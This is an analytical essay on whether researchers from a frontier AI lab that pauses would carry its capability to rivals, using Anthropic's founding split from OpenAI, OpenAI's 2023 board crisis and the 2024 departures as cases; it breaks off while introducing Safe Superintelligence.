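# Where researchers go when an AI lab stalls, splits or shuts down

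## The claim that a lab's staff would take its capability to rivals

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best published performance of the day. There are only a few, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders say the technology could do enormous harm, and outsiders reasonably ask why one of these companies doesn't just stop. A common reply is that if a leading lab stopped training more capable models, its researchers would take jobs with competitors and continue the work there, so its caution would delay the technology very little.

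The claim is that a large share of a lab's ability to build frontier models would reappear at rivals after its staff leave. Estimates of this share, called capability transfer, differ widely. For it to be large, the researchers would have to leave rather than stay to do safety work or maintain existing models. Enough of them would have to choose a rival frontier lab over a university, a start-up, a government post or early retirement, and they would have to be about as useful there as in their old jobs. The rival would also have to build better models sooner because of them, which is much harder than hiring them.

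The question matters because a pause by one lab is the only kind that could happen quickly. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that under American antitrust law, a formal agreement between labs to stop work looks like a pact among competitors to restrict output. Courts ordinarily condemn such pacts without hearing the justification. A lab that stops on its own runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with its competitors.

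### Two arguments against stopping alone

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that the company wants. That passage does not mention staff, and the essay never predicts that they would move to competitors. A rival could take the lead just by continuing its work, even if every researcher stayed at the paused lab.

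Readers of the essay understood it that way. Felstead quotes the sentence, then discusses the race, in which each lab thinks it is more careful than the others and concludes that it should continue. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) paraphrases the reasoning as a worry that a lab would fall behind technically and commercially if it halted.

Anthropic had made the same argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that a lab that slowed down while others did not would lose the lead to less responsible developers. PC Gamer quoted the key passage, in which Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's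 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American labs and policymakers similarly fear ceding the frontier to China. These arguments do not depend on staff changing jobs.

Holden Karnofsky comes much closer to the staff argument. He works at Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of the scaling policy, and he has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, a co-founder and its president. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he said, speaking for himself, that rivals would welcome an Anthropic withdrawal, partly because it would help them recruit people "who want to be on the frontier and want to win". He then considered a stronger hypothetical, in which everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stays away from AI companies. He thought the remaining players would pick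 up the investment and "a lot of the talent", and that progress would slow only slightly.

But when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether other labs would ease off if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky answered that AI progress would slow, mostly because people who now work on capabilities would stop. His two remarks are consistent if staff who want to be at the frontier go to a rival and those who came for safety mostly don't. He also says that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to pay the "safety tax", meaning the burden of precautions that competitors skip. If he is right, the claim that staff would take a lab's capability to rivals may be weakest for Anthropic. These are one interested person's guesses in conversation, and he gives no counts of where people have gone.

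The race argument and the staff argument imply different delays if the leading lab stops. As an invented example, suppose the leader would reach a given level of capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 18. If the leader stops and none of its staff move, the capability arrives six months later. If its former staff join the rival at once and make it a third faster, the rival gets there in 13.5 months, and the delay shrinks to about six weeks. If they make the rival 50% faster, there is no delay, and with any larger speed-up the capability arrives sooner than if the leader had continued.

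Let *L* be the leader's time, *R* the rival's time, and *s* the factor by which the arrivals speed the rival up. The delay from stopping is then *R*/*s* − *L*. The race argument is about the gap between *R* and *L*, which could be small whatever the staff do, while the staff argument is about *s*. The history of researchers changing labs provides some evidence about *s*.

### What a lab consists of, and what can leave

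A frontier lab's capability has six main parts: people, tacit knowledge, code, model weights, data and computing power. Tacit knowledge is what people have learned from experience but nobody has written down in papers or code. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model.

Staff can leave, though employers try to prevent it. Fortune (2025) reported that labs were holding on to elite researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete clauses, which bar them from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave.

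Departing staff take tacit knowledge with them, but probably not all of it. Some is held by individuals, such as the memory of which training runs failed and why, and some exists only among people who have worked together for years. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) makes this point about research programmes, which depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams. One person leaving alone takes only a fraction of this shared knowledge, but a team that leaves together may take most of it.

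Code and data belong to the employer, and a departing employee who copies them risks a lawsuit. In practice, it is hard to separate a person's experience from a company's secrets. Axios reports in the same article that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires.

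Model weights are also property, though a determined insider might manage to steal them. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026) that some people had expected Anthropic to secure its weights even against sophisticated technical staff with authorised access, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. But the claim about staff concerns people changing jobs, and those who do so lawfully don't take the old lab's model with them.

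Researchers who leave a lab do not take its computing power with them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that young labs may struggle to get enough GPUs, the chips that most AI training runs on, while established labs have spent billions on data centres and are priority customers for Nvidia, the main supplier. This is partly offset because many young labs have no customers to serve and can give most of their chips to research. Still, a researcher who founds a company may lack the computing power that an established rival would provide. A withdrawing lab's chips could also reach competitors if they were sold, or if a cloud company let the same machines to someone else. The owner of the chips would decide that, and a lab that wanted to slow the field could at least refuse to sell its own.

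Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that people account for a shrinking share of a lab's capability. It describes large-scale research progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources" and reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a recent Claude model, as with no AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. An engineer who resigns loses the old lab's internal tools and depends on what the new employer has.

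Choosing what to work on remains a human strength, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models to propose the next step. Mythos Preview did better than the researcher 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a good move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the results, so neither figure is independent. If labs are limited mainly by a shortage of good judgement, a few senior people may take more of a lab's capability with them than hundreds of engineers could. Even a mass departure would take less than the claim assumes if progress depends mainly on tools and chips.

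### Splits, stalls, closures and withdrawals

Researchers leave labs under quite different conditions, and the conditions affect who goes and where.

In a split, a group leaves a lab together and founds a new one while the old lab carries on. Anthropic began this way. According to Fortune (2024), its founders were OpenAI executives who left in 2020 because they thought the company was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

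A stalled lab stays open but falls behind, loses its leaders or runs short of money, computing power or results. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost its fourth co-founder within a year when Lilian Weng left in the summer of 2026. The Next Web reported that she joined OpenAI days later.

No frontier lab has closed, so discussion of closures is hypothetical. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) considers what should happen if investors lose faith and the two companies collapse. It suggests turning them into university research centres or, preferably, government agencies. Either would give the staff somewhere to go other than a competitor, if someone paid for it.

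In a withdrawal, a frontier lab decides to stop training more capable models. The company may close, or it may keep its customers, offices and payroll. Karnofsky described something like this when Wiblin asked him what would make him halt. He said that if he ran a lab whose model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part of it and would turn to safety research. The staff of such a lab could stay on in different jobs, unlike the staff of a lab that closes.

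No frontier lab has yet withdrawn for good. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it but, as Felstead notes, no lab paused. The labs that halted some training in 2026 described the halts as temporary.

Every available case is therefore an analogy, and each differs from a withdrawal in a different way. The founders of a new lab wanted to leave and chose whom to take with them. A stalled lab tends to lose people a few at a time, starting with those competitors most want. A withdrawal could put an entire research staff on the job market in the same month, including many who had been happy where they were.

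### Four questions for each case

Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. How many people left, and out of how many?
2. Where did they go?
3. What happened to the lab they left?
4. What did their new employer build, and how soon?

People leave labs all the time, so a count of departures needs a baseline. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept 78% of the people it had hired over the previous two years and Anthropic had kept 80%, Fortune reported that year. A lab can evidently lose about a fifth of its recent hires without halting its work. A count also doesn't show who left, and ten people who ran the main training effort could matter more than a hundred others.

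A researcher's move to a rival frontier lab supports the claim, and a move to a university or a safety institute counts against it. A move to a new company falls in between, depending on whether the company reaches the frontier and how many years that takes.

The new employer's later work is the hardest evidence to interpret. A rival would have released new models anyway, so a strong release six months after famous researchers join proves little. It is stronger evidence if a lab that had been falling behind starts to catch up, though labs often get new money and chips at the same time as new people.

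What happens to the old lab matters most when drawing lessons for a lab's withdrawal. The Next Web reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in June 2026. Google kept its chips, code and the rest of its teams, and it could hire replacements. A move like that strengthens a rival without weakening the field much.

Moves to a rival affect the field differently when the old lab has stopped. If 100 researchers leave one lab of 1,000 for another of the same size and the first lab refills their posts, 2,100 people are then building frontier models. If instead the first lab stops and 600 of its people join the second, the total falls from 2,000 to 1,600, and they all share one lab's chips unless the second lab also acquires the first one's. Headcount probably exaggerates the loss, since competing labs repeat a lot of each other's work, but the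 rival's gain in this example still only partly makes up for it.

Ordinary job moves could overstate or understate how much of a lab's capability would go to rivals. A lab that hires one well-known researcher has chosen that person and has a team and chips ready. If several hundred people applied at once, the same lab might not have enough computing power, teams or open roles to put them all to use. But ordinary departures don't include people who would never have quit a successful lab, and some of them would also be looking for work after a withdrawal.

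## The 2020–2021 split at OpenAI that created Anthropic

Anthropic's founding is the earliest well-documented case of a group leaving one frontier lab to start another, and enough time has passed to see what both companies did next. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI added that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably do less product development and more research.

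AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted Amodei, his sister Daniela, who had been vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine others among those who left. According to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished in 2026, the siblings left with "nearly a dozen" colleagues. Jack Clark, who worked on policy, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, announced their departures at about the same time as Amodei. Others followed over the next two months, Amanda Askell apparently as late as February 2021. OpenAI had employed about 60 people in 2017 and had grown since, so those who left made up less than a quarter of the staff, and probably much less.

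### Safety, credit and who was in charge

According to NDTV's *Better to follow your own vision*, Amodei left because his vision of AI and his approach to building it differed from OpenAI's. This fits To Vima's description of a memo he wrote in his last weeks there. In it he contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of advanced AI. He counted OpenAI among the market companies and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

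The reporters, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found years of personal conflict alongside the disagreement over safety. Much of it involved Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. The next year he agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge. He then learned that Sam Altman, who had taken over the leadership, had told both men they could fire Altman if he did badly. Amodei later kept Brockman off the language-model project. In early 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

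Near the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman.

Credit was also a source of tension. OpenAI's farewell notice describes Amodei as "collaborating with the team" on GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas his own website says he led the development of both. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* takes Hagey's reporting as support for the safety explanation, with slights and power struggles as additional factors. The motives are hard to separate, since someone who distrusts a company's leaders will also distrust their promises about safety.

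The group's personal history bears on what happens when a lab stops mainly because it made them unusually cohesive. Amodei's circle at OpenAI, nicknamed "the pandas", had worked together for years, so its members could take their shared tacit knowledge with them. Staff at a lab that stops might have no quarrel with their managers and no existing group to leave with.

### Eight of the 31 authors of GPT-3

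*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper that OpenAI published seven months before the split, lists 31 authors and their contributions. Eight of them (26%) joined Anthropic at its founding or in its first months: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark. A few more OpenAI researchers moved to Anthropic in later years, but OpenAI had changed by then and they left in different circumstances.

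International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* names seven co-founders from the company's October 2026 share filing. Five of them are among the eight. The other two co-founders, Daniela Amodei and Olah, did not write the GPT-3 paper. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also calls Mann a co-founder, though he is not one of the seven.

The eight were not a random quarter of the authors. The table groups the tasks that Brown and colleagues describe, and many people appear in more than one row. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

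| Work on GPT-3 | People credited | Joined Anthropic early |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and leading the research | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting the gains from scale and using them to guide the model's size | 2 | 2 |
| Running the pre-training experiments | 4 | 3 |
| Building the test tasks and their software | 8 | 6 |
| Writing the paper | 10 | 6 |
| Building the large models and training infrastructure | 7 | 3 |
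| Collecting and filtering the training data | 2 | 1 |
| Studying social effects, including tests on human readers | 6 | 2 |
| Writing the early code that split the model across chips | 2 | 0 |
| Tuning the computing clusters and writing fast GPU code | 7 | 0 |

Anthropic got the person who led the project, both people who had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and three of the four who ran the pre-training experiments. It got none of the nine people in the last two rows, who had made the hardware work. OpenAI therefore lost more research judgement and less engineering expertise than the headcount of one in four suggests.

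OpenAI also kept at least one experienced person in nearly every kind of work. Nick Ryder, the fourth of the pre-training experimenters, did not go to Anthropic. Neither did Alec Radford, who had first shown that language models can pick up a task from a few examples, nor Prafulla Dhariwal, who had written an early version of the code. The exception was the work on scaling, because Kaplan and McCandlish both left. Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University rather than an ordinary OpenAI employee, and Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* describes his job at OpenAI as research consultant. Kaplan and McCandlish had published their main results by the time they left, so OpenAI, like everyone else, could go on using them.

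The author list covers only one project at OpenAI. It leaves out Olah and most of the company's infrastructure staff, and some of the other 23 authors will have left through ordinary turnover.

### Whether the split slowed OpenAI

OpenAI reorganised on the day it announced the departure, making Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. It had released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 15 months later, in May 2020. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3. Between the two, it developed the GPT-3.5 models and used one of them for ChatGPT in November 2022.

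The split almost certainly delayed GPT-4 by far less than 19 months, the full amount by which the wait had lengthened. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 used several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for the largest GPT-2, which is roughly a hundredfold increase. Going well beyond GPT-3 required chips and money that OpenAI would have had to find even if nobody had left. The company was also building its first commercial products in these years, and it spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

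The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results, would be a better measure, but it can't settle the matter. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the series begins in December 2021, a year after the split, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The paper estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024. At that rate, a six-month delay would have lowered the best score by about 4 points. But in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the uncertainty range for a much later model, Gemini 3 Pro, is nearly 7 points wide, and Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are especially uncertain. The index could easily miss a six-month delay.

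The index is more useful for comparing OpenAI with its rivals. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held first place for about a year. The longest lead since then was just over three months, by OpenAI's own o1. OpenAI had lost the head of its GPT-3 project and a quarter of the paper's authors, but a little over two years later it had the best model in the world, so whatever damage the split did was not enough to let a competitor overtake it.

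This says little about a withdrawal, though, since OpenAI kept three-quarters of the authors and went on hiring for the same work.

### How long Anthropic took to reach the frontier

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It planned mainly to do research that needs a lot of computing power. A second round of $580 million followed in April 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By then Anthropic had about 40 people, so roughly two-thirds had joined after the original group.

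Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company finished the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and explained that the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed.

This implies that Anthropic thought it had a model better than any public one within about 15 months of its founding. Nobody outside the company could check that. A commenter in a forum thread about the essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* suggested that Claude might have been ahead of the public models but behind other labs' private ones. The 15 months is best treated as the company's own estimate of how soon it caught up with the publicly available models.

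The evidence is firmer for early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 at the top of Epoch's index. The Decoder puts this in February, while Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) dates Claude 3's release to March. Both are reasonable, since the model's version label carries the date 29 February and Anthropic announced it on 4 March. Claude 3 Opus therefore took the lead about 38 months after the beginning of 2021.

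The date may be slightly too early. The forum post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out at the time that Anthropic had mostly compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4 from a year earlier. OpenAI's newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, consistently beat Claude 3 Opus where there were figures for it. So "parity" is a fairer word for early 2024 than "lead", and a strict reader might put even parity a few months later.

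OpenAI released GPT-4 about 27 months after the split, and Anthropic took about 11 months longer to match it. Those 11 months roughly measure the delay from leaving behind OpenAI's code, model weights, data and chips, and from having to raise money and hire. The true delay could be longer, because OpenAI had newer models by the time Anthropic matched GPT-4, or shorter, because Anthropic had deliberately held back its own first model.

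It is harder to say how much of the speed was due to the people. Brown and colleagues had published the size of GPT-3, the mix of its training data and many of its settings, so a well-funded newcomer with nobody from OpenAI could have followed much of the same recipe. A fair test would compare Anthropic with start-ups of the same age and funding that had no one from a frontier lab, but there are too few of them. I would still guess that the founders' experience saved a great deal of time, since they had decided how large to make GPT-3 and had seen training runs go wrong.

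### Two frontier labs where there had been one

The split added a frontier lab without removing one. This is an odd outcome for a transfer of capability, because OpenAI kept nearly all of its ability after a small group left, and three years later Anthropic had about as much. A withdrawal would leave no old lab running.

Suppose OpenAI had stopped training new models the day Amodei left, and Anthropic had developed exactly as it did. A model as good as GPT-4 would have arrived in early 2024 instead of March 2023, about 11 months later, unless Google or another company got there first. But Anthropic would probably have developed differently. Many more than a dozen OpenAI researchers would have been looking for somewhere to go, which should have made Anthropic faster. Without ChatGPT, though, Anthropic would have missed the rush of investment that paid for Claude 3, which should have slowed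 it down.

Anthropic's founders gave safety as a reason for leaving OpenAI, and they built a rival, which also complicates Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that people who join a lab for the sake of safety mostly wouldn't carry on at a rival. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that many serious dangers may only appear in very capable systems and that some safety methods only work on large models, so researchers who stay far behind the frontier can't study what matters most. The company acknowledged that such work could speed up the technology it was worried about.

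Staff at a lab that withdraws could reason the same way. If the other labs are going to carry on, a safety researcher may think it better to work at one of them. The choice would depend largely on why the lab had stopped. People who had seen concrete signs of danger in their own model might refuse to help build another like it, while people who thought their managers had overreacted would have little reason not to join another lab.

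The split also put two labs in competition. The same forum commenter had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front but not lead, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were already pushing each other to move faster. Since Claude 3 Opus took first place, the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The best score also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, shortly after Anthropic drew level. The split shouldn't be credited with that acceleration, because Epoch points to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Competition may have encouraged labs to adopt those methods sooner, but the timing alone can't show it.

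### Whether a second Anthropic could find the money

Anthropic's founders brought experience but had to get almost everything else from outsiders. Before Claude 3 Opus, the company had announced funding rounds of $124 million, $580 million and, in May 2023, $450 million, totaling about $1.15 billion. Amazon committed up to $4 billion more in September 2023, and its cloud business, AWS, became Anthropic's main training partner. A group leaving a lab that had given up on frontier work might not find similar backers, and the 38 months would then be a poor guide to what it could do.

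Several of the early investors, including Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, and Anthropic presented itself to them as a safety company. These investors would presumably hesitate to fund researchers who wanted to restart work that their employer had abandoned as too dangerous. The departure was also friendly in public. Altman wished the founders well and said he looked forward to years of collaboration. A lab that had stopped on principle would have more reason to sue former staff who used its secrets.

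The cost of entry has also risen enormously. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), puts the total that Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Most of the money raised was still unspent, so the first figure overstates the cost of competing, but no new company could expect to reach the frontier of 2026 on the $1.15 billion that Anthropic had raised by mid-2023.

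The later investors Amazon and Google are in a different position because they sell computing power. A frontier lab is their customer as well as an investment, so another lab's scruples need not deter them. They have also accepted little formal control in return. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that mostly carries no votes, while a company belonging to the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic got these terms as a very successful company, and a dozen people with a plan could not demand them. But the terms suggest that large suppliers badly want frontier labs to exist.

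If a lab withdrew and freed computing capacity at the cloud suppliers, the remaining frontier labs could outbid a start-up for it. The shortage of money and chips is therefore a good reason to doubt that the lab's staff would soon build another Anthropic, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could continue their work at an existing rival, which would already have the chips.

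## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and the founding of Safe Superintelligence

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move together to Microsoft, which already had the chips they would need. The crisis ended after five days and they stayed, but no other frontier lab's staff has come as close to leaving together for a single employer. Several of them did leave in 2024, but hardly any went to Microsoft.

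### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been candid with it. A non-profit controlled the company, so the directors did not need the investors' consent. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, voted for the dismissal. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had raised concerns about Altman beforehand. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned in protest the same day, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki.

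Investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. Meanwhile, according to press reports at the time, the board asked Dario Amodei to run OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and he declined. Late on Sunday it made Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023) recounts. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted the view that OpenAI without such people would be "a shell of what it once was".

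On Monday the staff wrote to the board. Signature counts differ because people kept signing all day. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 out of roughly 770. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

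Mobile World Live reported that OpenAI employees had signed a letter demanding the board's resignation, the return of Altman and Brockman, and the appointment of two named outsiders as independent directors. If their demands were not met, they might follow Altman. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know* quotes their statement that Microsoft had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees". Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

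Altman and the board reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and he was chief executive again by the next day. Sutskever and two other directors lost their seats. Brockman and Pachocki returned to OpenAI, and Microsoft never set up its planned new team.

### Why Microsoft could have taken nearly everything

Microsoft already had access to much of the code, model weights and computing power that people normally leave behind when they resign. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, whose models trained in Microsoft's data centres, and it was selling access to those models to its own customers. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence, which nobody claimed OpenAI had built in 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in interviews that week that Microsoft had the rights and computing power to continue the work whatever happened to OpenAI.

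The staff would also have arrived together. Anthropic's roughly 11 founders had to hire people for most of the roles they had left behind, whereas this group included managers, infrastructure engineers and people who remembered why old training runs had failed. Non-compete clauses could not have stopped them, because California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce them.

Work would still have been delayed while Microsoft wrote several hundred contracts, rebuilt internal tools and agreed with OpenAI's board on which unfinished work the licence covered, and the board could have gone to court. But the interruption would probably have lasted months, whereas Anthropic needed more than three years to match GPT-4.

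Most of this depended on a commercial contract signed years earlier. If a lab withdrew without having licensed its technology to anyone, its staff could move just as freely, but their next employer would have none of their old code or models. A lab that wanted to keep the option of stopping would therefore have to examine its commitments to its cloud supplier at least as closely as its employment contracts.

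Microsoft was the obvious place to go only because Altman was going there. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was courting OpenAI's staff at the same time. Without a leader to follow, some of them would have taken offers like Benioff's, and the group would have scattered.

### Why the letter is weaker evidence than a move

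The staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and most of them presumably hoped that it would. By Neowin's account, they wrote only that they "may" resign. Signing carried little risk once hundreds had signed, because the company could not punish 700 people, but it would have been much riskier for the first 20. The jump from about 500 names to 747 within a day could mean that almost everyone agreed, or that the last few hundred did not want to be noticed for not signing. Some employees told reporters afterwards that they had felt pressure to sign and had never wanted to work at Microsoft, which they thought of as slow and bureaucratic.

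Employees also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging for outside investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A similar sale earlier in 2023 had valued it at about $29 billion, so an employee with a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price could expect roughly $3 million. If the company collapsed, the sale would be canceled and the shares might be worth nothing. Bringing Altman back was the surest way to save the sale, which went ahead in early 2024.

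The share sale makes the letter harder to interpret as evidence. It gave employees a motive to threaten to leave that had nothing to do with where they wanted to work. It also made actually leaving expensive, unless Microsoft compensated them for the shares they gave up. Microsoft said it would match their pay, but nobody signed a contract, and no one found out whether the offer covered shares that had tripled in value since the start of the year.

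If a lab withdrew and stopped training new models, its share price would probably fall sharply, and its staff would then have less to lose by resigning. Departures would therefore be more likely than they were at OpenAI, where employees' shares gave them a reason to want the company to survive.

OpenAI's staff rallied behind executives who wanted to keep building and had somewhere to take them. In a withdrawal, the executives would normally have made the decision to stop, so someone else would have to organise the exit, or people would leave one by one.

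The letter is much better evidence about whether a board can stop a lab against the wishes of its staff. The signatories complained that directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. OpenAI's charter puts benefit to humanity ahead of the company's interests, so the view was not absurd. Within two days of the letter, most of those directors were gone. The board had only dismissed a chief executive, but the staff could have made the same threat to leave if it had tried to halt research. Stopping a lab would probably require the agreement of much of its staff, and those who agreed would be less inclined to rush to a rival.

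### The departures of 2024

Of the first 12 people listed on the letter, at least five had left OpenAI by the end of 2024: Murati, Sutskever, Bob McGrew, Lilian Weng and Alec Radford. None of the five went to Microsoft.

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist. Jan Leike resigned at the same time. The two had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike wrote that products had taken priority over safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Within days OpenAI closed the team and spread its work across other research groups.

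By the end of May Leike had joined Anthropic to do much the same work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the scientific leadership of its alignment research after Leike left, joined Anthropic in August.

Murati left in September, on the same day as McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who ran the later stages of model training. The following February she announced Thinking Machines Lab. Zoph was one of its founders, and Schulman, who had left Anthropic, was its chief scientist.

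| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Went first to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | May | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder; training and alignment | August | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | May | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Daniel Levy | Researcher | By June | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September | Founded Thinking Machines Lab |
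| Barret Zoph | Head of post-training | September | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety research | November | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Alec Radford | Language-model researcher | December | Independent research |
| Miles Brundage | Policy adviser | October | Independent policy research |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Forecasting non-profit |

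The table lists well-known people and omits many engineers whose moves no newspaper covered. Of the ten, two joined a rival frontier lab, five founded new companies and three left frontier AI work. Famous researchers can raise money more easily than their colleagues, so the table almost certainly overstates how common it is to found a lab.

The two who joined a rival both said they did so to work on safety. Like Anthropic's founders, they don't fit Holden Karnofsky's suggestion about safety-minded staff, though they chose the competitor with the strongest reputation for caution. Schulman's case also shows how hard it is to sort people into safety and capabilities. He had developed one of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods and led much of the work that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, so any frontier lab would have learned from him.

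The effect of the arrivals on Anthropic's models is hard to see. The company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users preferred to OpenAI's best model, about three weeks after Leike joined, too soon for him to have contributed much. Schulman stayed for about six months.

Leaving OpenAI could be costly even for people who did not want to join a competitor. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. A lab that withdrew could in principle let staff keep earning shares as long as they stayed away from rivals, but this would work only if the shares were worth something.

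OpenAI hired far more people than it lost, growing from 770 employees during the crisis to about 4,500 in 2026. It also kept the research that the departing employees had started. The joint announcement by Safe Superintelligence and NVIDIA (2026) credits Sutskever with leading the research behind reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. His former colleagues still had the code, the chips and his ideas, and they finished the work after he left. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, four months after his departure.

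### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced his new company in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that it would have offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv to recruit the best people. His co-founders were Levy, who also came from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple.

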